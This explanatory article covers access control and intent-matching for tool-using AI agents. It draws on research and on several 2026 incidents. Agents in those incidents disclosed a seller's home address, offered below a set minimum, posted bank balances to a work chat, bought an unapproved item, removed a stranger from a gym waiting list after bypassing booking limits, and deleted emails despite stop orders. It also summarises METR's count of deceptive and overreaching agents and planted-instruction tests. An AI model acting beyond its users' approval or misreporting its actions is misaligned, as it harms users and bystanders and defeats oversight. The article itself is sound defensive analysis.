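# Controlling what an AI agent may do, and checking that it understood the request

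## One tool call and the two questions to ask about it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks for someone by operating other software. It may search a calendar, send an email, pay an invoice or delete a file. The model itself produces only text, so it operates other software through structured commands known as tool calls. A tool call consists of a tool name and parameters, which are the values the tool needs, such as a date, an amount or a recipient. The number of available tools has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. A rising share of those tools take actions rather than only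 look things up.

Even when nobody attacks it, an AI agent can do something it has no permission to do, or something permitted that the user did not ask for. A permission check addresses the first failure by testing, outside the model, whether the rules allow a proposed tool call. An interpretation check addresses the second by testing whether the proposed call matches what the user asked for.

### From the request to the action

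Suppose that a company lets its travel agent software buy tickets up to $400, and that an employee writes: "Book me a flight from Boston to LAX on December 4." The host, meaning the ordinary program that runs around the model, passes this request to the model together with descriptions of the available tools. The model reads the request and emits a structured call. The host executes the call and returns the result, which the model can use in choosing its next step. Here the first call would be a search for fares. The second might look like this:

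```
book_flight
  origin:       BOS
  destination:  LAX
  date:         2026-12-04
  price_usd:    310
```

The model copied only one of the four values directly from the employee's request. It turned "Boston" into an airport code, added the year to the date, and took the price from the search results. A mistake in any of these steps could make the call differ from what the employee asked for.

The call is still text until the host executes it, so checking it at this point is much easier than undoing a purchase. Surapani and colleagues call this the policy enforcement point, and they argue that systems should decide permission there for each action instead of relying on one broad grant at the start. They count reading data as a tool invocation, as well as changing it. They also separate authentication, which establishes who is making the call, from authorization, which settles whether that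 caller may take this particular action. An agent with a valid company login would pass authentication no matter which flight it tried to book.

### Two questions, four outcomes

The travel magazine AFAR, in an article on airlines and booking agents, mentions a mistake in which an agent sends the traveller to LAN, the airport of Lansing, Michigan, instead of LAX. If the call above had LAN as its destination and the same $310 price, it would still pass every permission check. The login is valid, the agent may use the booking tool, and the fare is under the limit. But the employee would have a ticket to the wrong city, quite possibly a nonrefundable one.

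In the reverse case, the agent finds the right flight to Los Angeles on the right day, but the fare is $450. The model has understood the request, but the company's rule forbids the purchase. The employee's request doesn't change this because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a user might request something that the organisation running the agent prohibits.

Conventional access control checks whether a credential has permission to call a given service. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that agents raise a further question, whether the user's current request justifies the call. Each question can be answered yes or no, so there are four possible outcomes.

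| | As the user asked | Not as the user asked |
|---|---|---|
| Within the rules | LAX at $310: the call should run | LAN at $310: the interpretation check should stop it |
| Against the rules | LAX at $450: the permission check should stop it | LAN at $450: either check can stop it, but there are two faults to repair |

The bottom right cell shows that when a call is refused for one reason, the rest of it may still be wrong. The permission check blocks the $450 Lansing fare only because of its price. If the agent responds by looking for a cheaper fare, it may find Lansing at $310, and the check will let that call through.

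The top left cell can also go wrong when a check blocks or delays a correct action, which is called a false stop. The effect can be large. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, built a system that compares sensitive values in a call with the user's intent. It completed 46.7% of harmless tasks when it could not ask a person to confirm, and 93.3% when it could. They attribute the lower rate to endpoints that the system could not trace or resolve. Their main benchmark is synthetic, and they gave the system the user's intent instead of having it infer the intent, so the figures are weak evidence of how often false stops would occur in a live system.

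The question of what the agent may do also takes priority over the question of what the user meant. In Zhu and Wang's design, the user's request can narrow the static policy, the fixed outer limit on the agent's actions, but can never widen it. Their intent certificates, which are short-lived records of what a request justifies, depend on this rule. The survey *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) likewise treats user permissions and the matching of actions to intent as related but distinct, and notes settings in which permissions must work against the user's aims. The $450 ticket is a small example, since an agent that was better at serving the employee's wishes would be more likely to buy it.

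### Where a wrong reading comes from

Checking the interpretation is harder, partly because the same wrong value can arise in several ways. At least five of these are common enough to distinguish.

- A misspelling. The employee means LAX and types LAN, which happens to be a valid code for a real airport, and the model copies it faithfully.
- An ambiguous phrase. "LA" could mean LAX or one of the smaller airports nearby, and "next Friday" often fits two dates. The security vendor Adversa AI, in *OWASP ASI02* (2026), recounts how a coding agent took a request to clear a project's cache and deleted a whole drive.
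- A missing detail that the agent fills in. The request leaves out the date, and the agent picks one. A request with such a gap is an underspecified request. If nothing in the conversation or in the sources that the agent consulted supports the value, it is an ungrounded parameter, which some authors call a hallucinated parameter.
- A value copied wrongly. The request reads LAX and the call reads LAN. Zhu and Wang give the example of a bookkeeping entry for 23.50 that turns into 2350 on its way into the call.
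- A condition forgotten during a long task. The employee says at the outset that the ticket must be refundable, and many searches later the agent buys one that is not. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of publicly reported failures, list a case of July 2025 in which a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

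These histories matter because they affect how an error can be detected. Comparing the call with the request reveals the copying error but misses the misspelling, because LAN appears in both. Finding the forgotten condition requires checking the whole conversation, since the call may look fine against the latest message alone. The request contains nothing to compare with the filled-in date. That is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove an error, because someone has to supply the year for "December 4" and users wouldn't want the agent to ask.

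In the Lansing case, the agent chose the right tool but set one parameter wrong, so checking only the choice of tool would miss the error. The access-control system *MetaPermit* (2026) therefore uses a language model to rate the tool and its input separately. It rates the tool on a scale from a direct match with the user's aim, through prerequisite and supporting steps, to a mismatch. The input must agree with any values the user stated, and a reasonable choice is enough for those the user left open. If the system cannot parse the rating, it marks both tool and input as mismatched.

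Even a value from a reliable source may not be one the user authorized. LAN, for example, could come straight from the airline's own list of airports. Ameur and colleagues found on their benchmarks that trusted but unauthorized values pass a check on provenance (where the value came from) and fail only when the system compares them with the user's intent.

### Why a check never sees the intention itself

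So far "what the user asked for" and "what the user wanted" have stood close together, but they are different things, and no check has access to the second. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the agent's choice of action at step *t* as

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ )

Here *f* is the language model, *p* is the user's written prompt, *Tr* is the record of earlier actions and their results, and *M* is the memory the agent keeps between tasks. The sign ~ means the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different calls on different runs. The user's intention is not an input, so the model has only the prompt and any evidence of the user's wishes in the record and memory. A check placed after the model can have no more information about the intention than this unless it asks the user or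 consults another source.

Siu and colleagues define functions, which they call oracles, that would measure whether an action serves the user's objective. They use them to describe the information a perfect check would need, but allow that perfect versions may not exist in practice. Zhu and Wang tie their definition of intent to the enforceable content of the request and leave aside the user's "unobservable mental state". They distinguish the request as the user stated it, the system's interpretation of it, and the part of that interpretation that the static policy permits. A permission check covers only the third, so it can miss an error in how the system interpreted the request.

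Users also cannot close the gap simply by writing more. According to *AgentTracer* (2026), a system for detecting attacks on agents, the request is the most direct expression of intent, but it usually gives a high-level goal and omits the details needed for a comparison. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that users cannot specify every permission beforehand because the possible actions are too many and depend too much on circumstances.

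Even a careful request can leave out a preference that matters. A writer for AFAR asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from any Washington airport to Cancún, with specific dates and bag rules. After 21 minutes the agent found a $767 ticket and paused to ask before buying it. Google's AI Mode, a conversational search, took under ten seconds to find a flight for $138 less on the same terms. As AFAR describes it, the request set no condition on price, so the more expensive ticket arguably met it, though it was hardly what the writer wanted. The pause was an approval prompt, a question to a person before a particular action runs, and it gave the writer a chance to add the missing preference.

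An interpretation check compares an action with evidence of what the user intended. The evidence may be the request, an earlier message, a stored preference, a calendar entry, or the answer to a question, and a system should rely on some of these more than others. Zhu and Wang accept only the authenticated user's message as a source of authority. Attachments, web pages, tool results and long-term memory may inform the agent's planning, but they cannot authorize anything, since an outsider might have written them. Under this rule, if the employee typed LAN and the calendar shows a meeting in Los Angeles on December 4, the agent should not buy a different ticket based on the calendar alone, but it has a good reason to ask.

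### Honest error in security guidance

Security guidance for agents deals mostly with attackers but gives some attention to mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists accidental harm to users from misaligned agent actions as a risk alongside attacks. The best-known list is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation for software security, published in December 2025 after working with more than 100 experts. Its second entry, ASI02, is "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". The launch text, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), summarizes this entry as agents that "bent legitimate tools into destructive outputs".

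An early draft of the entry, M and Goodman's *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, describes an agent that has "a legitimate, trusted tool but uses it unsafely". One reviewer asked them to add a case with no adversary, in which an agent picks up a wrong fact and then calls the right function with the wrong parameters, for instance by entering a false income figure in an accounting file. The Lansing error was of the same kind. Summaries of the published list also cover misuse without an adversary. Microsoft names ambiguous instructions among the causes, and Snyk's training lesson *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* points out that the problem arises even when the agent stays within its permissions.

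However, the category does not match the two questions. The draft's first example was an email summariser that could also delete and send messages. A reviewer objected that this was a classic permissions problem, and the drafters agreed but kept the example. Removing the delete function from a summariser fixes that problem, but a similar restriction would not help the traveller, because a booking agent has to be able to book and some employees do need to go to Lansing. Sources also classify actual cases inconsistently. The launch text puts the Replit deletion under rogue agents, its tenth entry, while Adversa AI treats it as tool misuse.

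Adversa AI also asserts that most incidents of tool misuse involve no attacker, but gives no count. The registry of Kumar and colleagues allows a partial check of this. Of its 487 records, 92 are failures without an adversary, and 87 of those did real harm, but nearly half of the 92 involve physical machines rather than generative systems. Among the records in which a generative system itself acted and someone suffered harm, a large minority (34 of 81) had no adversary. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, warn that their collection reflects what people disclose and cannot give failure rates. The registry also covers more than tool misuse. They compared it with InjecAgent, a widely used security test with 1,054 cases. Every case begins with an attacker's instruction, so an agent could pass them all and still book Lansing by mistake.

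## Five incidents with personal agents

The five incidents below all became public in 2026, and none involved an attacker. In each one, a user gave an ordinary task to a personal agent, which works through the user's own accounts, and the agent did something the user did not want. Most of the evidence comes from the users, who posted screenshots or talked to reporters. The companies have said much less, so some of the causes given below are inferences.

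### The keyboard sale

Meta announced its personal agent Muse on September 8, 2026. The company designed it to run for longer and take more initiative than a typical chatbot, Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Later that month Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, including one for a computer keyboard. The fullest account is an Associated Press story, which the Los Angeles Times published as *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

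Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave him Robb's home address and agreed to an evening pickup. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", but nobody came down. He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. According to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, Muse then sent him an apology in Robb's name and only afterwards told Robb what had happened.

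Reports differ on the price. NDTV Profit gives a listing price of CA$15, while the Indian newspaper Mint reports that Muse accepted $600. The Los Angeles Times story gives no figure for the keyboard. Robb complained of a lowball deal, but his main objection was that he had approved neither the deal nor the visit.

After going through the records with Meta's staff, Robb later added that Muse had offered him a choice during setup between allowing it to message Marketplace buyers once or always, and he had chosen "Allow Always". This is a standing permission, which a user gives once and which covers later actions without a new question. SMARTmania reports that the messages followed a template containing the pickup address, which Robb had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to ask him before it accepted any particular offer.

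Meta says Muse stayed within its settings. According to Mint, the company found no breach of its privacy controls but said it would make the permission prompt clearer. The Cypriot newspaper Politis, in *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, reports that Meta executive David Singleton said the company had examined similar reports earlier and that Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly in those cases. Robb insists that this did not happen in his case.

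According to the explanation Muse generated when Robb asked for one, he had supplied the address as a pickup point and separately approved automatic replies, and Muse had wrongly combined the two into permission to send the address to buyers. This fits the other evidence, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. Meta has rejected another such account. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that when a journalist asked Muse how it had obtained the content of his private messages, Singleton called its answer inaccurate.

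If Meta is right about the settings, the permission check worked as configured, and the problem was that a single choice allowed too much. A Marketplace seller can accept an offer by writing a message. A check that tests only whether Muse may send messages would therefore treat a message giving out a home address the same as an answer about the keyboard's condition. Mint describes this as a gap between permission for a task and approval of an action. Requiring Robb's approval before Muse accepted an offer or disclosed the address would have closed that gap. Robb would have had to answer perhaps two questions per sale, and Muse could still have done the bargaining.

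The "Yep I'm here!" reply was a separate fault. Nothing in the conversation showed that Robb was at home, so the agent had no basis for saying so, even if it was allowed to send the message.

Robb then told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked some friends to test whether it would obey. Politis, which draws on the Guardian, reports that it gave the address to five more people. It is unclear from the reports whether the standing permission was still active at that point. If it was, Robb was relying entirely on the model to follow his instruction. He later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. The buyer from the dispute came back and bought something else.

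### The price $100 too low

Robb also complained about a different item. He had set a minimum price for it, but Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged the error when the Associated Press asked about it and made no further comment, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Robb had stated a minimum price and the agent offered a lower one, so the scope of the permission was not in dispute. An interpretation check could easily have compared the two prices, provided it could find Robb's minimum in an ordinary sentence. A permission check could also have caught the error. If Muse had stored the minimum as a fixed limit outside the model, the host could have blocked any lower offer, however the model had interpreted the conversation.

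Neither control would have needed Robb's attention at that moment. The address was harder to protect automatically. The minimum price applied to every buyer from the start, but he wanted some buyers to have the address once he had agreed to a sale.

### What Muse's settings cover

Meta explained how Muse's permissions work when it opened Muse to adults in the UK. Users choose which services to connect and can limit the access, for instance by letting Muse read email but not send it. Before it sends an email or buys something, Muse shows the user the action and waits for approval. Purchases need approval every time, but for other tasks users can let Muse proceed without asking, choose how long that permission lasts, and withdraw it. They can also inspect a record of everything Muse has done and every permission they have approved.

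The rule on purchases was not new. PPC Land describes three ways of paying through Muse, each with an "Allow or Deny" prompt. But as Meta words it, the strict rule protects the user's money when Muse buys something. Selling the user's belongings and disclosing an address appear to be among the other tasks, for which the user can give standing permission. A time limit would not have helped Robb much either, since his sale went wrong within a day.

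Meta also states that each approval covers only what the user approved, and that a separate security agent checks Muse's actions and outgoing information against the permissions granted. But if the system has recorded a broad permission to message buyers, the security agent will find nothing wrong, even if the user thought he was agreeing to something narrower. The clearer prompt that Meta promised would address this, but its UK announcement does not describe any new wording.

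### Bank balances in a work chat

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a startup, used two agents on Grok Bot, a service from SpaceXAI. He named one "Personal CFO" and gave it read-only access to his bank accounts. The other, "Chief of Staff", was connected to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. According to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished, Personal CFO posted a message in a team chat with a screenshot of his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project, and his regular payments for Netflix and car insurance. An employee alerted him to the message.

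Mac wrote afterwards that the agent had confused chat groups with similar names and had handled "an ambiguous instruction badly". The article does not quote the instruction, so outsiders cannot judge how ambiguous it was. Mac is also the only source for SpaceXAI's side. He said the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

The read-only setting prevented the agent from moving money but didn't limit where the agent could send the information it had read. Mac had thought his personal and work agents were separate, and the article doesn't explain how the personal one could post to the company's chat.

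A permission check could have enforced the separation he had in mind by blocking every message from the personal agent to a work chat. This rule can be applied without understanding the instruction, and it works here because Mac's bank balances did not belong in any work chat. If the agent had confused two family chats it was allowed to use, the rule would not have blocked the message. An interpretation check would then have been needed to detect that two group names fitted the request and ask Mac which one he meant.

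The same article describes a milder mix-up of this kind. Shalini Dinesh had Muse organise her son's birthday party, and it merged two invited children who shared a first name into one guest. She caught the error by checking the list herself. It was still only in a draft, whereas Mac learned of his agent's mistake from someone who had already read the message.

### A purchase with store credit

Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco, used an agent from the startup Instinct for shopping, taxis and flights. After returning a swimsuit, she asked the agent to show her alternatives from the same site. It selected one and sent her a link to approve it. She told the Wall Street Journal that she never approved it, but she then received an email confirming that she had bought a bikini. She could not cancel the order and, when the article appeared, hoped to return it.

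According to Benning, Instinct sends an approval link for anything charged to a credit card, but this purchase used store credit. The article includes no statement from Instinct. Her account would explain why the agent asked for approval but the purchase went through without it. Instinct may have required approval only for card payments, even if it also sent the link for other purchases.

On this account, the designers had tied the approval prompt to a means of payment, but users care about whether the agent buys something, and they regard store credit as money. Purchases made with gift cards or loyalty points could also bypass the prompt. A rule that covers every purchase, as Meta's does on paper, avoids the problem if the software recognises all of these transactions as purchases. A stricter design would tie each payment to terms that the customer had approved.

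The agent also misinterpreted Benning's request. She had asked only to see alternatives, but it placed an order. A check that compared the order with her request could have stopped it without any information about the payment. The agent made a similar mistake when it booked a dinner reservation in New York despite having information about her other plans that night. She had it cancel the booking and ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head, which the restaurant did. She still estimated that the agent works perfectly 90% of the time.

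### A stranger's place on the waiting list

Robb, Mac and Benning bore most of the consequences of their agents' mistakes themselves. In another case, involving a gym, the consequences fell on someone who had never dealt with the agent. *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* (Gupta, 2026) places the gym in Melbourne. The user, whom press reports call Andrew, works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. He was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running it with Anthropic's model Claude.

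According to The Indian Express, Andrew asked the agent to book him into one of the gym's popular morning classes. The agent reported that it had found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. The booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and the agent described the removal as a test of whether it did. Andrew told the agent to undo the removal, but it could not put the other customer back. He then had it draft an email to warn the software's provider.

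Accounts differ slightly on what he asked for. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to move him up the list. In The Indian Express and in NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, he asked whether this was possible. Taken literally, that question calls only for an answer, but he already knew that the agent had got past one of the gym's limits, so it could also be read as a request to act. He did not ask for another customer to lose a place on any of these readings.

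The missing permission check belonged in the gym's booking software. Even if Andrew's agent had sensible permissions, including permission to cancel his own bookings, the gym's system would still have accepted a cancellation of someone else's. Only that system could reliably establish whose reservation it was and refuse. Requiring Andrew's approval before any change to another person's booking would have been a second safeguard, but it would have depended on his agent recognising that the booking was someone else's.

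The evidence for this case is weaker than the coverage suggests. Most reports repeat a single story by the Australian broadcaster ABC, and Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* qualifies that story's claims throughout. The company behind the booking software told the ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, issued a notice about the case, but the notice cites the ABC's report and does not mention any investigation by the agency.

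ASD pointed out that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. It advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review their actions, especially when those actions might affect other people. It advised makers of online services to authenticate users properly and test their software for weaknesses. The advice to service makers, if followed, would have protected the other customer even if Andrew had ignored the advice to individuals.

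### "Confirm before acting"

Summer Yue directs work on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she was testing OpenClaw on her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Then she connected her real, larger inbox, and the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

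Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of instant messages in which she pleads with the agent and orders it to stop. The orders had no effect, and she had to run to the computer where the agent was operating. The incident drew wide attention because of her job. Fortune (2026) wrote that for one day she was the most talked-about person at Meta.

LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during "compaction" of the large inbox. In compaction, an agent condenses its earlier conversation because a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. If the condensed version leaves out an instruction, the model continues without it. This would be a case of a condition being lost during a long task, and it would explain why the agent had worked well for weeks on a small inbox. The reported cause rests on Yue's account, and no published test confirms it.

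Yue had in effect written her own approval prompt, but only as an instruction to the model, which still controlled whether to wait for her answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person may step in too late once the agent has started.

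A program outside the model could have enforced Yue's instruction. Yan built one that stands between the agent and its tools and applies a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" to each call. With "ask" set for deletion, every attempt to delete an email would have waited for Yue's answer, whatever instructions the model had lost. With "never", the agent could still have suggested emails to delete, which was all she had asked for. The "ask" rule can fail, because people in Yan's experiment often approved actions that went beyond their requests.

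### METR's count of 44

Five cases don't show how often agents act against their users' intentions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, keeps a public list of incidents in which agents clearly did so. The list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had 44 entries as of June 2026. The Decoder gave the same figure in a later report, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

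METR scores each incident for deception and for overreach, which means acting beyond the user's task. It found elements of both in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

The way METR collected the incidents limits what the number can show. Eighteen come from its own capability tests, where it found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating and listed those that seemed most interesting on a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents, which METR searched with the help of a language model. Of these, 21 appeared in Anthropic's reports on its own models and three in an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed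 to provoke misbehaviour, and it warns that companies may have missed or not reported more severe incidents.

A company that publishes more about its models will therefore appear more often on the list, even if its models behave no worse. The public cases include no press stories such as Robb's. METR also counts only agents that deliberately acted against the user's intention, so an agent that confused two chat groups, as Mac's apparently did, would not qualify. There is no total number of tasks, so the count of 44 cannot be converted into a failure rate.

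### The control that failed in each case

The table lists Robb's two complaints separately because they need different controls. The last column is based on the published accounts. For the gym and work chat cases, it lists more than one control that could have worked.

| Incident | Control that failed | Control that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Muse gave out Robb's address and agreed to a pickup | A standing permission that covered more than he understood | An approval prompt before the agent accepts an offer or discloses the address |
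| Muse offered $100 below Robb's minimum | No effective comparison of the offer with his stated limit | An interpretation check on the price, or a fixed minimum enforced outside the model |
| Grok Bot posted Mac's bank balances at work | No enforced separation between personal data and work chats, and no effective check of the recipient | A permission check that bars the personal agent from work chats, or a question when two group names fit |
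| Instinct bought a bikini for Benning | An approval prompt that, by her account, covered only card payments | An approval prompt for every purchase, whatever the means of payment |
| OpenClaw removed a gym customer from a waiting list | No permission check in the gym's booking software | A check in that software of who owns the reservation, with an approval prompt on the user's side as a backup |
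| OpenClaw deleted Yue's email | An instruction in the prompt with no enforced permission behind it | A permission check outside the model that blocks deletion or holds it for approval |

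## What a permission check can enforce, and what it cannot see

Yue's instruction to wait for her answer existed only in the prompt, so once the agent stopped following it, nothing else prevented the agent from acting. Computer security has long used a reference monitor for this problem. For an agent, this is a component outside the model that every tool call must pass through and whose rules the agent cannot change. If the agent could reach a tool by another route, the monitor would miss the call, and if it could edit the rules, it could permit itself anything. Surapani and colleagues' case for checking each action rests on the same principle, known as complete mediation.

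*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind, consisting of a language for writing rules and a core program that applies them. The core is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs that a program has stated properties. Ordinary Python code around the core passes calls to it and runs the tools. The agent may propose calls, but it may not change the rules or issue approvals. This boundary does not isolate arbitrary Python code, so an agent that could run its own code in the same process might get around it.

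### One call through the monitor

In the main example, an agent has to email the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. Before the agent starts, the application installs the rules. The body of the email must come from a tool named Sanitize, which copies only approved fields from the report. The recipient must be the address that a particular directory gives for Alice. The rule has an empty slot for this address because nobody has looked it up yet. The agent gets one attempt at sending. The email must also be allowed by two separate lists, one of the user's permissions and one of the most the application itself permits.

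The agent then reads the report, runs Sanitize and looks Alice up. The directory returns alice@example.org, and the monitor stores this address in the slot. Now the agent proposes the email:

```
Send
  body:       s   (the result of Sanitize)
  recipient:  a   (the address from Alice's record)
```

Here *s* and *a* are names for stored results, and the monitor looks up their values itself, so the agent cannot claim to send the public summary while submitting the private report. Each stored value also has a sensitivity label, and a combination of values takes the highest label among them. If the agent pasted one confidential paragraph into the summary, the whole email would count as confidential and the monitor would block it.

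The monitor compares the recipient with the address in the slot and checks that the body came from Sanitize, that its label is Public, and that both lists have a send left. If any test fails, the call never reaches the mail tool. If all pass, the monitor records the attempt and deducts one send from each list before the Python code runs the tool.

Because the deduction comes first, a failed email still uses up the permission. This is a sensible precaution when nobody can tell whether the message went out before the connection broke, since a retry might send it twice. But if the message never went out, the rule blocks a harmless retry. This is a false stop, and someone has to grant a new permission before the email can be retried.

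### Limits that depend on earlier calls

The one-send rule needs a memory, because a second email may be identical to the first. Spending limits have the same character. Suppose that the company with the $400 fare limit also allows at most $1,000 per trip. Three tickets at $310, $400 and $310 each pass the fare limit but cost $1,020 together. A monitor can catch this by keeping the total already spent, *S*, and allowing a new payment *a* only if

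*S* + *a* ≤ 1,000

After the first two tickets *S* is 710, so the monitor refuses the third.

Agenra can enforce a spending limit only roughly, because its quotas count actions, not money. A rule can restrict each payment to a range of amounts and limit the number of payments. For example, a rule that allows two payments of at most $500 each keeps the total within $1,000, but it also refuses a third payment when the first two were only $100 each. Each quota also applies to a single permission. If a policy has two permissions that cover the same airline, the agent can use up both quotas, so the real limit is their sum.

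If the monitor checked two payments at the same time, it might approve both because each fit within the remaining budget, even though together they exceeded it. Agenra avoids this by handling one call at a time, which its proofs assume. In a review of 89 sources on agent authorization, Surapani and colleagues name the lack of limits on the combined effect of several calls as one of the main gaps in existing systems.

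Such limits make it easy to introduce errors when editing the rules. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the policy lists the permissions in that order. Agenra searches from the top and uses the first permission that fits. Someone then makes a seemingly harmless edit that widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time, which the original policy forbade.

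A better search would not always help. If one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, the monitor must use up one of them to allow A before it receives the next request, which could be B or C. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore built a checker for changes to the rules. On 51 changes they wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that kept every earlier workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the email quota from one to two preserves every old workflow but also allows a second email.

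### What the proofs establish

The proofs are about whether Agenra applies its rules correctly. Each one depends on inputs that someone else has to get right.

| What the proofs establish | What they assume |
|---|---|
| Every admitted call had permission on both lists, and no permission exceeded its quota | Every call passes through the monitor, one at a time |
| The body of the email came from Sanitize | Sanitize really removes the confidential fields |
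| The recipient is the address that the chosen directory returned | The directory has the right address |
| A certified change to the rules keeps every sequence of calls that worked before | Outside services return the same results under the old and new rules |

Some of the proofs cover the code that runs, while others cover a simplified model of it. None of them covers the Python layer that translates the rules and invokes the tools, or the descriptions of what each tool does. In one test, Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool that deletes files in batches but declared fewer deletions than it performed. The monitor checked the declared deletions and let the undeclared one through.

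This guarantee is still useful because a mistake in the checking code could affect every rule at once, and the proofs make such a mistake much less likely. Reviewers can then concentrate on the rules and the data.

### A missing rule and a wrong address

The monitor cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. For example, the first version of the email policy required the body to be public but did not require it to come from Sanitize, so unrelated public text could go to Alice in place of the report. Shivakumar and colleagues found the gap by replaying calls from their agent trials. The policy would have allowed five emails with the wrong kind of body that their simpler, handwritten guard would have blocked.

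They added the missing rule, and it rejected all five while allowing the six legitimate orders in which the agent could do the work. But the new rule checked only which tool produced the body, so the output of Sanitize passed even if the agent had run it on some other document. Another rule closed that gap by requiring the input to Sanitize to come from the private report. The tests used planted text to mislead the agent, but an agent that opened the wrong document by mistake would get through the same gap.

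The wrong-address case is harder because the email can go to the wrong person even when the policy is complete and the monitor follows it exactly. Suppose the directory still lists an address for Alice that now belongs to another employee. The monitor puts this address in the slot, finds that the recipient matches it, and allows the email. If the agent had tried to use Alice's correct address from a recent message, the monitor would have refused. If a second lookup returned a different address, the slot would close for the rest of the task, but the monitor does not detect the error if the directory returns the same wrong address every time.

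An earlier error can have the same effect. The application, not the monitor, turns the user's request into rules, so if the user meant a different Alice, the rules name the wrong person. Agenra keeps a fingerprint of the application's interpretation of the request so that auditors can later see which interpretation was in force, but the fingerprint does not show that the interpretation was correct.

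Shivakumar and colleagues also ran trials with live agents, using the policy without the Sanitize requirement. When they planted instructions to send the raw report, an unguarded agent running the model Qwen sent it in 15 of 20 trials. It never did so with Agenra or with the handwritten guard, so these trials don't show that the verified monitor stops more bad calls than a careful ordinary one. Under attack, Qwen completed only 5 of 20 tasks with or without a guard, so blocking the wrong email didn't help the agent send the right one.

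### Roles, attributes, scopes and Progent

Most companies already have permission systems, which differ mainly in what their rules can refer to. Role-based access control gives permissions to job roles. Attribute-based access control also considers properties of the person, object, action and circumstances. OAuth, a widely used standard, gives an app a token that lets it act on someone's account without knowing the password. Each token has one or more scopes, which are named kinds of access such as reading a calendar. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built for AI agents, has rules about tools and their parameters.

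| Form | Example of a rule | What the example leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Sales staff may book flights | Price, date and destination |
| Attributes | Sales staff may book economy flights up to $400 on working days | The total over several bookings |
| OAuth scope | This app may create bookings | Which bookings, and at what price |
| Progent | Allow the booking tool when the price is at most $400 | The total over several bookings |
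| Agenra | Allow two bookings of at most $500 each | Whether either booking is the one the user wanted |

An attribute-based system could enforce a limit on a total if other software kept the running sum and supplied it as an attribute. Progent's rule language has no counter, but Progent can easily be added to an existing agent by placing a check between the agent and its tools.

For each proposed call, Progent looks up the rules for that tool and fills in the actual parameters. It applies the rules that forbid something before those that allow something, and it blocks any call that no rule covers. Depending on the rule, Progent then ends the task, asks the user, or returns an error to the agent. In the experiments, it returned an error with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or parameters. This lets the agent continue the task, but it could also lead the agent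 to replace the refused $450 Lansing ticket with a permitted $310 one.

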